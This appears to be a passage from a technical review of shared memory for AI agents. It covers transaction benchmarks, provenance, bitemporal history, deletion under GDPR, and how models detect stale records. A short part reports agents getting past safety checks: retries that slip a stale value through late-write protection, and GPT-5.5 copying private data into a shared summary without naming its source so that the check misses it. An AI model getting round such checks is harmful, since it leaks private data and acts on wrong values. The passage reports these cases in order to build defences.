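The main test has 90 cases. Sixty contain a trap, such as a false tool result, a late write or private information leaking into a shared record. The other 30 are ordinary tasks, and a method fails them if it refuses legitimate actions. Another 56 cases are harder, and most of their traps combine several problems. Li and colleagues compared MemTX with five published designs and with versions of three of them with one MemTX feature added. The table shows the share of cases each method handled correctly.

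| Model | 90 cases, MemTX | 90 cases, best baseline | 56 harder cases, MemTX | 56 harder cases, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.956 | 0.822 | 0.875 | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.811 | 0.678 | 0.518 | 0.446 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.922 | 0.811 | 0.911 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.756 | 0.778 | 0.929 | 0.768 |

MemTX came first with four models in the main test. With GPT-5.5, it got two fewer cases right than a baseline that had MemTX's revocation feature, a statistical tie. In 24 further refund episodes, Li and colleagues counted irreversible actions based on a wrong value. MemTX led to none with any model, while the best baseline led to them in 12.5% of episodes with Qwen2.5-14B and in 25% with each of the other models.

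Li and colleagues wrote the cases and reimplemented the baselines. They also designed the harder cases so that a method without a particular MemTX component would fail some of them. So the results are decent evidence that the components work and that adding just one of them to another system isn't enough, but weak evidence of how often these problems occur in real stores. Li and colleagues also left the requirement for an action-safe record out of the tests with language models, because the stores started with no such records. When they applied the strictest setting to every transaction in such a store, MemTX lost 13 to 17 of the 56 harder cases because agents could no longer see the ordinary committed records.

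A particularly important failure for shared memory in the harder cases occurs when an agent copies private information into a shared summary and then acts on it. Every method failed every such case with every model. MemTX would block the summary if the agent declared which record it came from, but GPT-5.5 copied the text without declaring a source. Similarly, if an agent restates an ordinary fact from r1 without naming r1 as the source, the new record can pass the ancestor check even after somebody has revoked r1.

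The other failure involves retries, which can let a stale record through as easily as a good one. Suppose the company extends its window to 21 days on Friday, and an agent commits this from the website. Another agent, whose transaction has been open since Wednesday, then tries to commit "14 days" from the old signed policy. MemTX aborts the transaction because it is late. The agent retries with a new snapshot, and the outdated value now takes precedence because the signed policy has higher authority than the website. With three of the five models, retries like this defeated the protection against stale values under every method.

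A store could make this harder by keeping a record of failed attempts. *Beyond Memory* allows a deferred or quarantined proposal to return only under a new identifier linked to the old attempt. Extending this rule to late writes would let the store detect when an agent offers the same old evidence again. Better error messages also help. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and counted how often four small models tried again. The models retried 48% of the time when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, but 1.6% of the time when it identified the failed condition and gave the current value.

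### Requiring a supporting passage

*MemTxn* checks only whether a record matches its source. An agent has to cite a passage for each new value. A program accepts the value only if the passage appears in the source and contains all the value's words in the same order. In a test on 239 proposed records, the program accepted all 60 that the source supported and rejected all 179 that the testers had altered by inserting a negation, substituting a word or changing the word order. A Qwen model doing the same job accepted 72 of the altered records.

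The rule takes little compute and needs no model call, but it checks wording, not meaning. It would reject "two weeks" if the policy says "14 days". It also lets an agent leave words out, so an agent could shorten "refunds are not available after 14 days" to "refunds are available after 14 days", because the remaining words are still in order. The test included inserted negations but no deleted ones. A conclusion such as r2 usually has no passage to cite.

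The rule also passes an accurate copy of a false page, so it would accept both r1 and r5. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation, which an agent can still trace to its source after the booking is cancelled. When two accepted records conflict, MemTxn shows the agent the one with the later date, so if r5 is dated Thursday, the agent sees a 30-day window again. Still, the passage rule would be a better evidence check for MemTX than the writer's own confidence, at least for facts copied from documents.

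### When to check, and when to ask

An agent can't settle every doubt by reading a document. It can look up the length of a refund window, but it has to ask the customer what "make it like last time" means. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) gave models a piece of information from an earlier conversation and a later task that might use it. The models had to choose whether to save the information, use it only once, check an outside source or ask the user.

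The test used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B. With a short list of rules in the prompt, the models chose to check in 16 to 18 of the 18 cases that required it. They asked the user in only 1 to 9 of the 12 cases that required a question. The gap between the two rates was statistically significant only for the two open models. The rules also left out some situations in which a model should ask.

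In separate runs without the rules, the models either named their choice or called a tool to carry it out. The named choice matched the tool call in only 23 to 57% of cases, and Gemma4-E4B called the tool for saving 41 times out of 70. The two prompts also differed in wording and in the role they gave the model, so the tools may not fully explain the mismatch. Even so, leaving the decision to check entirely to the model seems unwise.

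### What a check is worth

The bookkeeping for a careful commit takes little time. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a stricter system, which requires every document, rule and permission that an agent relied on to still be valid when its action takes effect. The prototype added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. Finding and reading the evidence takes far longer, so an agent can't do it for every record.

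Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that the decision should depend on the action as well as the record. A 60-day-old address may be good enough for sending routine documents but not for sending something valuable. Let *p* be the probability that a record is false, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is, *c* the cost of a check, *r* the probability that the check gives the right answer, and *d* the cost of declining to act. If the agent acts only when the check confirms the record, the expected costs are:

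- act at once: *pL*
- decline: *d*
- check first: *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]*d*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that r2 is false, a check costs $1 and is right 90% of the time, and declining means passing the case to an employee, which costs $5.

| Refund | Act at once | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| $50 | $10.00 | $3.30 | $5.00 |
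| $200 | $40.00 | $6.30 | $5.00 |

The agent should pay the $10 refund without checking, check before paying the $50 refund, and pass the $200 refund to an employee without checking. Checking is the best choice for refunds between about $13 and $135. Above that, the price of the check and the risk that it confirms a false record together make checking more expensive than passing the refund to an employee. If the check were always right and its price stayed the same, the agent would never need to pass a refund to an employee without checking first.

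This is a good argument against a single standard for every record, but it only covers one action at a time. In a shared store, a hundred agents might each pay a $10 refund because of r1, and a single $1 check on Monday could have protected them all. It makes sense to check widely used records, such as the refund window, before committing them, and to check a record about one order only when somebody wants to act on it.

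Wang and colleagues tested a system based on this reasoning in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool use, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. A policy of checking everything spent more and still let harmful actions through in 24% of cases. The system was cautious, though, and an approved action went ahead in only 44% of cases. In AppWorld, another simulated environment, a simpler version saved 21% on checks, but 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action, and it completed slightly fewer tasks than the fixed policy.

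An agent that can check only a limited number of records also has to choose the right ones. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave six models from the Claude and GPT-5.6 families six memories and let them check two. One memory banned a certain discount, but a newer record had lifted the ban. The models checked this memory in about a fifth of cases, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on this memory, the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

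Showing the models the date of the latest source record didn't measurably help. Adding one sentence that told them to prefer checking memories that state a limit on something they might do did help. In a store with three such memories, it raised the number of correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. But the outdated memory in this test was a ban on the most tempting action, so it was the kind of memory the models had been told to check. r2 is a permission, so the same instruction would make the models less likely to check it. For the shop, a better rule would be to check whichever record would do the most harm if it were false.

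## What to keep when a record is replaced

If a check confirms the signed policy and the shop accepts r4, agents should stop using r1, but somebody still has to decide whether r1 stays in the memory store. Some developers of agent memory overwrite or delete the old value, while others keep it and mark it as replaced, as Kumiho does with its chain of revisions.

### Erasing or keeping

Keeping old records can have drawbacks. *FSFM* (2026), a proposal for selective forgetting, argues that redundant records make it harder to retrieve the right one, and that stored passwords and private data give attackers more to steal. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives an example of the retrieval problem. A runner tells an assistant that their best time over 5 km is 27:12, and months later mentions beating it with 25:50. A search for the runner's personal best typically returns the older message,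 because it states the old time as a plain fact, while the newer message mentions the new time only in passing.

Labeling old records can prevent many of the outdated answers that erasing them is meant to prevent. Qin and Lu tested several memories on long streams of facts in which later values replaced earlier ones, with the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent. In the shortest stream, the agent gave the outdated value for 37.5% of the questions about replaced facts when its store kept every version. The rate fell to 6.3% when the same store numbered the facts and listed them in order of arrival. Saving space is a weaker reason to erase, since an agent reads only what a search returns, and old text that the search leaves out takes up little more than disk space. Privacy is the strongest reason, because labeling private text doesn't remove it.

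Keeping r1 has three main uses. It lets agents answer questions about the past, which a model that rewrote records in place mostly couldn't do in PACMI's test. It lets an auditor see what information the agent had when it paid Tuesday's refund. It also lets the shop undo the replacement if the signed policy turns out to be a forgery.

Even hiding old values from ordinary searches can make answers less accurate. On 78 questions about updated facts, Qin and Lu dropped each retrieved message that a later one had replaced, which cut outdated answers from 23.6% to 10.9%. When they did the same for all 500 questions in the benchmark, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.6%. It fell most on questions such as "how many films have I watched?", because the answer depends on all the earlier messages as well as the last one.

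### Two time lines

A store needs to keep two periods for each record to answer questions about the past correctly. Valid time is when the fact was true in the world, and system time is when the record was current in the store. Database researchers call records with both periods bitemporal.

The table below assumes that the policy has been in force for months, so r4 is a correction. It also assumes that the shop withdraws r2 and r3 along with r1, and rejects r5 because the policy outranks the web page. Each period includes its first day but not its last.

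| Record | Content | Valid time, as the record gives it | System time |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 30 days | From Monday | Monday to Wednesday |
| r2 | Order 841 can be refunded | From Monday until the window closes | Monday to Wednesday |
| r3 | Summary of r1 and r2 | From Monday | Monday to Wednesday |
| r4 | 14 days | From the policy's start date | From Wednesday |
| r5 | 30 days | From Monday | Never current, but kept for audit |

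A question about the past then needs two dates. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, writes it as asof(*M*, *tᵥ*, *tₛ*), which returns the current records in memory *M* whose valid time contains *tᵥ* and whose system time contains *tₛ*. On Thursday, the shop can ask:

| Question | Valid time | System time | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the window now? | Thursday | Thursday | 14 days, from r4 |
| What did we believe on Tuesday? | Tuesday | Tuesday | 30 days, from r1 |
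| What do we now think the window was on Tuesday? | Tuesday | Thursday | 14 days, from r4 |

The second answer explains why an agent paid the refund on Tuesday, and the third shows that the payment was a mistake.

If the company had instead shortened the window on Wednesday, r4 would be valid only from Wednesday. The store would also add a row recording that the 30-day window held until then, with a system time starting on Wednesday. The third answer would become 30 days. In a store with a single date per record, these two cases would look the same.

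### How Graphiti and TOKI store the history

Graphiti, the software behind the memory service Zep, stores facts as links in a graph and gives each link a validity period. According to Qin and Lu, a new fact ends the old link's period instead of deleting the link, and timestamps settle conflicts. This works well for updates but has the same weakness as Mem0's hosted service if the system misdates a record such as r5.

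TOKI, Wang's system, keeps everything in one table. Its columns hold the fact, its provenance, the start and end of both periods, a confidence score and the rule that settled the last conflict. A hidden column marks each row as current or audit. The two periods preserve the history of a conflict but don't settle it, so TOKI chooses between conflicting records by the latest write, the higher confidence, an outside confirmation or a written policy. It saves the rejected record in an audit row that ordinary searches skip. If the shop chose the latest-write rule, TOKI would still pick r5 on Thursday, but the shop could recover r4.

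Wang argues that if a language model picks the winner, the store has to keep the verdict too. If the model prefers r4 with probability *p* each time it compares r4 and r5, two separate runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9. In a test with a frontier model, five systems that queried the model again each time changed their verdicts between consecutive trials 17 to 20% of the time on average. TOKI, which looked up the stored verdict, never did in 245 pairs. Without a stored verdict, an auditor who reruns the comparison may get a different decision from the one the shop made.

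Wang lists Graphiti among the systems that lose overwritten facts, but Qin and Lu found the old value in every Graphiti store in their retraction test. They probably disagree because Wang requires a versioned audit row for the losing record, while Qin and Lu looked only for the value. Both papers present rivals to Graphiti, so neither is a neutral source. TOKI gives a better account of past decisions, but on 50 questions from LoCoMo, Wang found no significant difference in answer accuracy between TOKI and Mem0, Graphiti or Zep.

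### What a provenance entry should hold

A kept record is much more useful with a full account of its origin. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general provenance model that Wang and colleagues' survey of agent provenance draws on. PROV describes provenance with entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a record or a web page. An activity uses entities and produces new ones, and an agent, which can be a person, a company or a program, is responsible for the activity. A derivation links an entity to an earlier one it came from.

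Database researchers also distinguish three kinds of provenance according to what they explain:

- Why-provenance lists the sources that together justify a result.
- Where-provenance gives the place from which a value was copied.
- How-provenance shows how the sources combine, with multiplication for sources needed together and addition for alternatives.

Let *w* be Monday's reading of the web page, *o* the details of order 841 and *m* a manager's waiver. The how-provenance of r1 is *w*, and r2's is *wo*, because r2 depends on both the window and the order. The waiver gives r2 an alternative reason, so its how-provenance becomes *wo* + *mo*. To check what survives if the page is wrong, a program sets *w* to zero. This leaves *mo*, so r2 still stands, as it did in Doyle's system.

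The summary r3 depends on both r1 and r2. Without the waiver, its how-provenance is *w* × *wo* = *w*²*o*. The square means the web page entered the summary twice, once through each record, so the two statements in r3 aren't independent evidence for a 30-day window.

TOKI uses how-provenance. When r4 replaces r1, TOKI adds their provenance together and stores the sum with r4. If *s* is the signed policy and *w* is the web page, r4 then has the provenance *s* + *w*. Such a sum usually means that either source alone is enough, which would imply that the web page supports a 14-day window, although the page gives 30 days. It would be better to store only *s* with r4 and keep *w* in the audit row.

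A complete entry for r3 might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entity | r3, version 1, "The refund window is 30 days. Order 841, bought 20 days ago, can be refunded." |
| Activity | Scheduled summary on Monday evening, with the model and prompt version |
| Agent | The summarising program, run by the shop |
| Used | Every record in the model's context, here r1 and r2 |
| Derived from | r1, version 1, and r2, version 1 |
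| Original sources | The web page, with its address and a saved copy from Monday, and the details of order 841 |
| Why | {*w*, *o*} |
| Where | First sentence from r1, second from r2 |
| How | *w*²*o* |
| Valid time | From Monday |
| System time | Monday to Wednesday |
| Status | Retracted on Wednesday, because the shop retracted r1 after accepting r4 |
| How the links were recorded | By a program that logged the model's context |
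| Protection | Only the logging program can write this entry |

The last two rows follow Wang and colleagues' advice to note how provenance was produced and what protects it from tampering. Few of the systems they surveyed report any protection against tampering.

The "used" and "derived from" lists are the same for r3, but they often differ. A program that summarises fifty records may take its text from only two of them. The "derived from" list is better for corrections, because it avoids withdrawing records that never relied on the error. The "used" list is safer for deletions, because any record in the context could have influenced the summary.

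### When the replacement is itself retracted

In another example from Qin and Lu, a client's budget is $30,000. A message then raises it to $50,000, and a week later the client says the increase was a mistake. The budget should return to $30,000, but the client doesn't repeat that figure. A store that overwrote the old figure can't recover it, and one that keeps unlinked messages may still contain it without showing that the $50,000 replaced it.

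Qin and Lu built a memory called P-Mem that keeps one current value for each matter, linked to the value it replaced. A new observation can replace the current value, add support for it, stand beside it as an open alternative, or retract it. After a retraction, P-Mem follows the link and restores the previous value.

The test used 140 cases based on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Each case stated an object's location once. A false update then gave a different location, and a later message retracted the update without naming the original location. The retraction came either directly after the false update or after 32 unrelated events. The table shows how often each memory recovered the original location, counting only cases where the memory had accepted the false update.

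| Memory | Recovered, no events between | Recovered, 32 events between | Original location still in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Mem | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P-Mem with old values deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Search over all messages | 97.9% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Graphiti | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first two rows are true almost by definition, since a program can't restore a value it has deleted. Graphiti's result is more informative because it still had the original location in every case, but Qin and Lu report that it had no operation for reopening a link it had closed. So keeping old values is not enough to make a mistake reversible. However, the 0% after 32 events comes from only 16 cases, and the small model that all the systems shared may have hurt Graphiti's results. On a different test, a larger model raised Graphiti's score from 15% to 77%.

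P-Mem was also better at following a series of changes. After eight moves of the same object, it gave the current location in every case, while a search over all messages did so in 25% of cases. The search had usually found the right messages, but the model couldn't put them in order. In natural conversation, however, P-Mem got 52.6% of questions about updated facts right when it answered only from its current values, compared with 69.2% for a search over the original messages. The small model missed updates that people mentioned in passing, and P-Mem often filed the same fact under different names. Original messages are therefore worth keeping even in a store that tracks current values.

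If the signed policy turned out on Friday to be a forgery, P-Mem would make r1 current again. But r1 comes from a web page that may be years old, and coming before r4 is no evidence that it is true. Doyle's program would restore r1 only if the reason for r1 still held. The shop should probably restore r1 but mark it as needing a check. It should also give r1 a new row whose system time starts on Friday, so that the store still shows that agents used the 14-day window from Wednesday to Friday.

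### What repeated rewriting does

A model can merge r1 and the new record into one text instead of keeping or deleting r1, and then revise that text as more information arrives. Many agents maintain lessons from past tasks this way. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that such a memory often improves at first and then gets worse.

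One test used 19 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model wrote lessons from the puzzles and their correct solutions, revising the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of them. When it instead wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of revision. Both runs used the same puzzles and correct solutions, so the loss came from how the model updated its lessons.

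To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do at each update:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Use the original examples, with no notes | 76.6% |

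Rewriting notes gave the worst result. Showing the model earlier notes also did harm, because it carried their mistakes into new ones. Deleting notes helped, which is a reason to erase them. But deleting a bad summary is much safer than deleting the evidence behind it, because a model can write another summary from the evidence.

Stronger models had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave coding agents full control over their own memory for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, so its memory was still useful at the end. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost 22 points from their peak.

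These notes were lessons about solving puzzles, and such lessons are harder to summarise than a refund window. The results are therefore stronger evidence about summaries such as r3 than about single facts such as r1. For r3, the safest approach is to keep the original records and write a new summary from them when something changes, rather than editing the old one. Agents can't keep every original record indefinitely, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to condense the records, but not after every interaction.

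### When the law requires deletion

None of these reasons for keeping a record automatically overrides a person's right to have their data deleted. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure "without undue delay", with exceptions such as when another law requires a company to keep the data. The refund window isn't personal data, so the shop can keep r1 and r4 indefinitely. But r2 and r3 concern order 841, which the shop can connect to a customer. If that customer makes a valid erasure request, the shop has to erase the customer's data from both r2 and r3, and superseding r2 doesn't do that.

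Lowering a record's search score isn't deletion either. Ding and colleagues point out that the right query can still find the record. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows that deleting every message that mentions a fact can also fail to remove that fact. If a user deletes "I live in Paris" and the reply that repeats it, later replies may still reveal the city. Ohrimenko therefore treats every reply that had the deleted message in its context as affected, and traces the effect through all later replies.

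Current systems do badly at forgetting information on request. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something in invented conversations. None handled more than 1.5% of the requests correctly from start to finish. They either left the information open to simple attacks or deleted far too much. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika with invented users in June and July 2026. Deleting all memory greatly reduced what the agents disclosed, but all five still disclosed some information.

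*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measured how much deleted information survives in records derived from it. The researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote summaries and facts from them. The model copied 60 word for word. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, an attacker with access to all files and current encryption keys could recover information about 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each message with its own key and destroying that key only reduced the number to 67, because the model's copies were encrypted with different keys.

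Their system, Linera, makes the key of each derived record depend on the keys of the records behind it. For r3, the key would be

*k*(r3) = *H*(*k*(r1), *k*(r2), *u*)

where *H* is a function that scrambles its inputs irreversibly and *u* is a secret value for r3 alone. The key of r2 depends in the same way on r1 and the order details. If the shop destroys the key to the order details, r2 and r3 become unreadable, even in backups that the shop can't edit, while r1 stays readable. With Linera, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. This protection requires the longer "used" list. When the system linked each record only to the three most similar items in its context, the attacker could still identify the topic of 13 secrets.

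The drawback is that deleting a message also deletes every summary that drew on it. If a summary draws on *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, its chance of surviving is about (1 − *p*)^*f*. With *f* = 100 and *p* = 1%, this is 37%. In the test, summaries of whole sessions also drew on earlier summaries, and deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the derived records. When the model instead wrote facts from four messages at a time, only 3.8% were erased.

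A store can rebuild most of what it loses. For the session summaries, the answer score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion. It returned to 27.9 after the model wrote new summaries from the remaining messages, which took 19 minutes. The shop could likewise delete r3 and write a new summary without order 841. Editing the customer's sentence out of r3 would be quicker, but a model could leave a trace of it elsewhere in the text.

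An audit history can keep data that someone has asked to delete. Ameur and colleagues asked Mem0 to delete its memories of three secrets. All three were still in its files afterwards, partly because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories. TOKI's guarantee that a losing record stays recoverable at every later time creates a similar conflict, and P-Mem never deletes anything. Both would need an exception for personal data.

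Redaction, as in Anthropic's memory store, is a reasonable compromise. The shop could remove the text of r2 and r3 and any saved copies of the order details, and keep only the dates, the links and identifiers that don't lead back to the customer. An auditor could then see that two records existed and that the shop deleted them on request. But if a later record about the order were retracted, the shop would have no earlier value to restore, and its agents should treat the answer as unknown.

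## Can a language model tell that a record is out of date?

A store can supersede or retract a record only after a model or a program has noticed that new evidence bears on it. Suppose the shop's memory store also says that a customer lives in Oslo. If the customer writes "I've moved from Oslo to Lyon", an agent only has to spot an explicit contradiction. If the message is "I start my new job in Lyon on Monday", it doesn't mention the address, so the agent has to infer that the address may be out of date. An agent that retrieves both the old address and a new one still has to choose the right one when it ships the parcel.

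### Explicit contradictions

Language models handle explicit updates well when the whole history is in context. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested frontier models under this condition on simple generated timelines in which one sentence replaces an earlier value with a new one. The models gave the current value every time.

Older models did worse as the history grew. On a benchmark of numbered statements, where the statement with the highest number is the current one, GPT-4o's score fell from 92% with 6,000 tokens of history to 60% with 262,000, according to figures collected in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026). Its score on questions that combine several facts fell from 28% to 5%. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) reports 93% and 41% for the same model at the longer length, when the model first listed the candidate values and a separate step then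 picked the current one.

A store must first recognise that two records concern the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A store that matched records by full name and overwrote the old value returned the current value first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. Matching names by approximate spelling raised it to 71.4%, or 83.1% when the program also matched the name in the question. For a store that compared records by closeness of meaning, short forms reduced the figure from 85.9% to 51.3%. Kumiho has the same difficulty when agents use different names for the same topic.

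Long conversations make contradictions harder to find. In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 users with about 204,000 tokens of conversation each. Some facts changed, some stayed the same although the user later contradicted them, and some preferences depended on the situation, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. They tested six memory systems on these conversations, using GPT-5.0 mini wherever a system needed a language model.

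| Memory system | Correct after a true update | Correct after a false contradiction | Correct about a conditional preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% |
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% |

LangMem did best on updates and worst, or joint worst, on everything else, as one would expect from a system that treats most later statements as updates. The six systems detected false contradictions in only 7 to 25% of cases. The middle column is a questionable test, though, because the benchmark simply defines the later value as false. A real user who gives a second birthplace may be correcting the first, and the best response is probably to ask.

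### Implied contradictions

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later message implies, but does not state, that an earlier one is out of date. In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The two messages appear among unrelated conversations, with up to 150,000 tokens in total.

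Each scenario comes with three prompts. The first is a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request based on the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third is an open request, such as a commute plan for the week. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same attribute and the second is for knock-on effects.

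| System | Direct question | Outdated assumption | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
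| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The gap between the first two columns is the most worrying result. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always answered correctly that the user had moved, but it usually accepted a question that assumed the user hadn't. Customers often ask questions like that. PACMI needed its premise check for the same reason.

Some of the scenarios may require the model to infer too much. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later reports a bark scorpion in a boot and relentless dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has left Portland. But the user could be on holiday. Although human experts reviewed every scenario, a model that hesitates over such evidence isn't necessarily reasoning badly. The job in Lyon is also inconclusive, since some people keep a home in another city.

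LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered 56.1% of those incorrectly. The problem started earlier, when the new evidence arrived. LightMem found the old record in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update.

The newest models with results on STALE seem to be Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which Sun and He (2026) used together in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*. Claude Sonnet 5 drafts a response, and an audit then looks for outdated assumptions in it. These are hard to find when the draft doesn't state them. For example, a list of weekend ideas for Seattle may assume that the user lives there without saying so. When GPT-5.5 started from open-ended drafts like this, it found only 38% of the outdated assumptions. Sun and He's system therefore also lists what has changed about the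 user and tests the draft against each change. This scored 73.6%, compared with 68.6% for their previous version. Both versions audited the draft, so the comparison doesn't show how Claude Sonnet 5 would do alone.

### When the model sees both values

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the last step by giving two models four numbered statements and telling them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the set contained the current value and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the old value replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in every new error the model answered with the old value. But the updates were invented and often contradicted common knowledge; in one, Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may have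 preferred Beaumarchais, the real author, because of their training rather than because his name came first.

Murshed found a similar effect with real facts. Two stores always returned the same correct record first, but one also kept and returned outdated versions. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the outdated versions and 32.7% with them. GLM-4.6 fell from 97.9% to 68.4%. Showing the year beside each record almost closed the gap, raising accuracy with the outdated versions to 98.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 95.7% for GLM-4.6.

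Showing dates therefore works very well and takes almost no effort, provided the dates are right. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four Qwen3 models a prompt in which a calendar listed a meeting in Room B and an old note listed it in Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, always ignored the plain note. When the note looked newer and more plausible, the same model followed it every time, while the smallest, with 0.6 billion, followed it in 63% of cases. Dating the note one day later than the calendar caused most of the effect. The larger models were misled by the false date because they read the dates correctly. Record r5 has the same kind of misleading date.

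### Losing the current value before anyone asks

The current value often never reaches the model. Patel used 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed to compare models that saw the relevant conversations in full with models that answered only from their own notes, which were limited to 300 characters and rewritten after each session.

| Model | Full conversations | Own notes |
|---|---|---|
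| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-4.1 mini's score on 25 questions fell from 68% to 28% when the number of sessions rose from two to 48, and notes 24 times as long didn't raise it. More space alone doesn't seem to help, although a test of 25 questions could easily miss a modest gain. Patel attributes the drop to poor updating, but part of it is forgetting. When asked where a friend called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. Training on invented timelines helped Qwen2.5-3B a little, raising its score from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78 in a single training run.

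*A-TMA* (Shi, Tang and Tung, 2026) separates failures of storage, retrieval and interpretation. Its 800 questions are about either a user's current situation or a former one, so the store has to keep both. The paper's addition, also called A-TMA, labels records as current, historical or part of a transition and selects those that fit the question.

| Memory system | Both values in the store | Right evidence retrieved | Correct answer |
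|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.7% | 30.2% | 18.8% |
| InsideOut | 100% | 23.9% | 11.7% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 71.1% | 52.4% |
| Graphiti with A-TMA | 100% | 80.9% | 63.5% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 91.6% | 78.7% |
| A-Mem with A-TMA | 100% | 92.5% | 81.8% |

Mem0 mostly failed at storage and InsideOut at retrieval, while Graphiti also answered many questions wrongly after finding the right evidence. Qwen2.5-3B, which wrote the answers, is a very small model. A stronger one would probably narrow the gap between the last two columns, but it couldn't recover values that Mem0 hadn't stored. In MemConflict, too, most wrong answers came from failed retrieval. The main exception was LangMem on questions about updates, where it found the right record for 78% of them but answered only 50% correctly.

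None of the tests described so far used the strongest models of December 2026. Stronger models should help most with implied contradictions and with choosing between two visible values, and least with records that a store has lost or filed under the wrong name.

### What a logic test predicts

*AGM-Bench* tests belief revision directly, with 2,400 artificial reasoning problems and seven models. All seven usually accepted the new sentence (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency). They regularly broke Inclusion, which forbids adding more than the new sentence warrants, and Preservation, which protects unrelated beliefs. After several revisions, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over several revisions.

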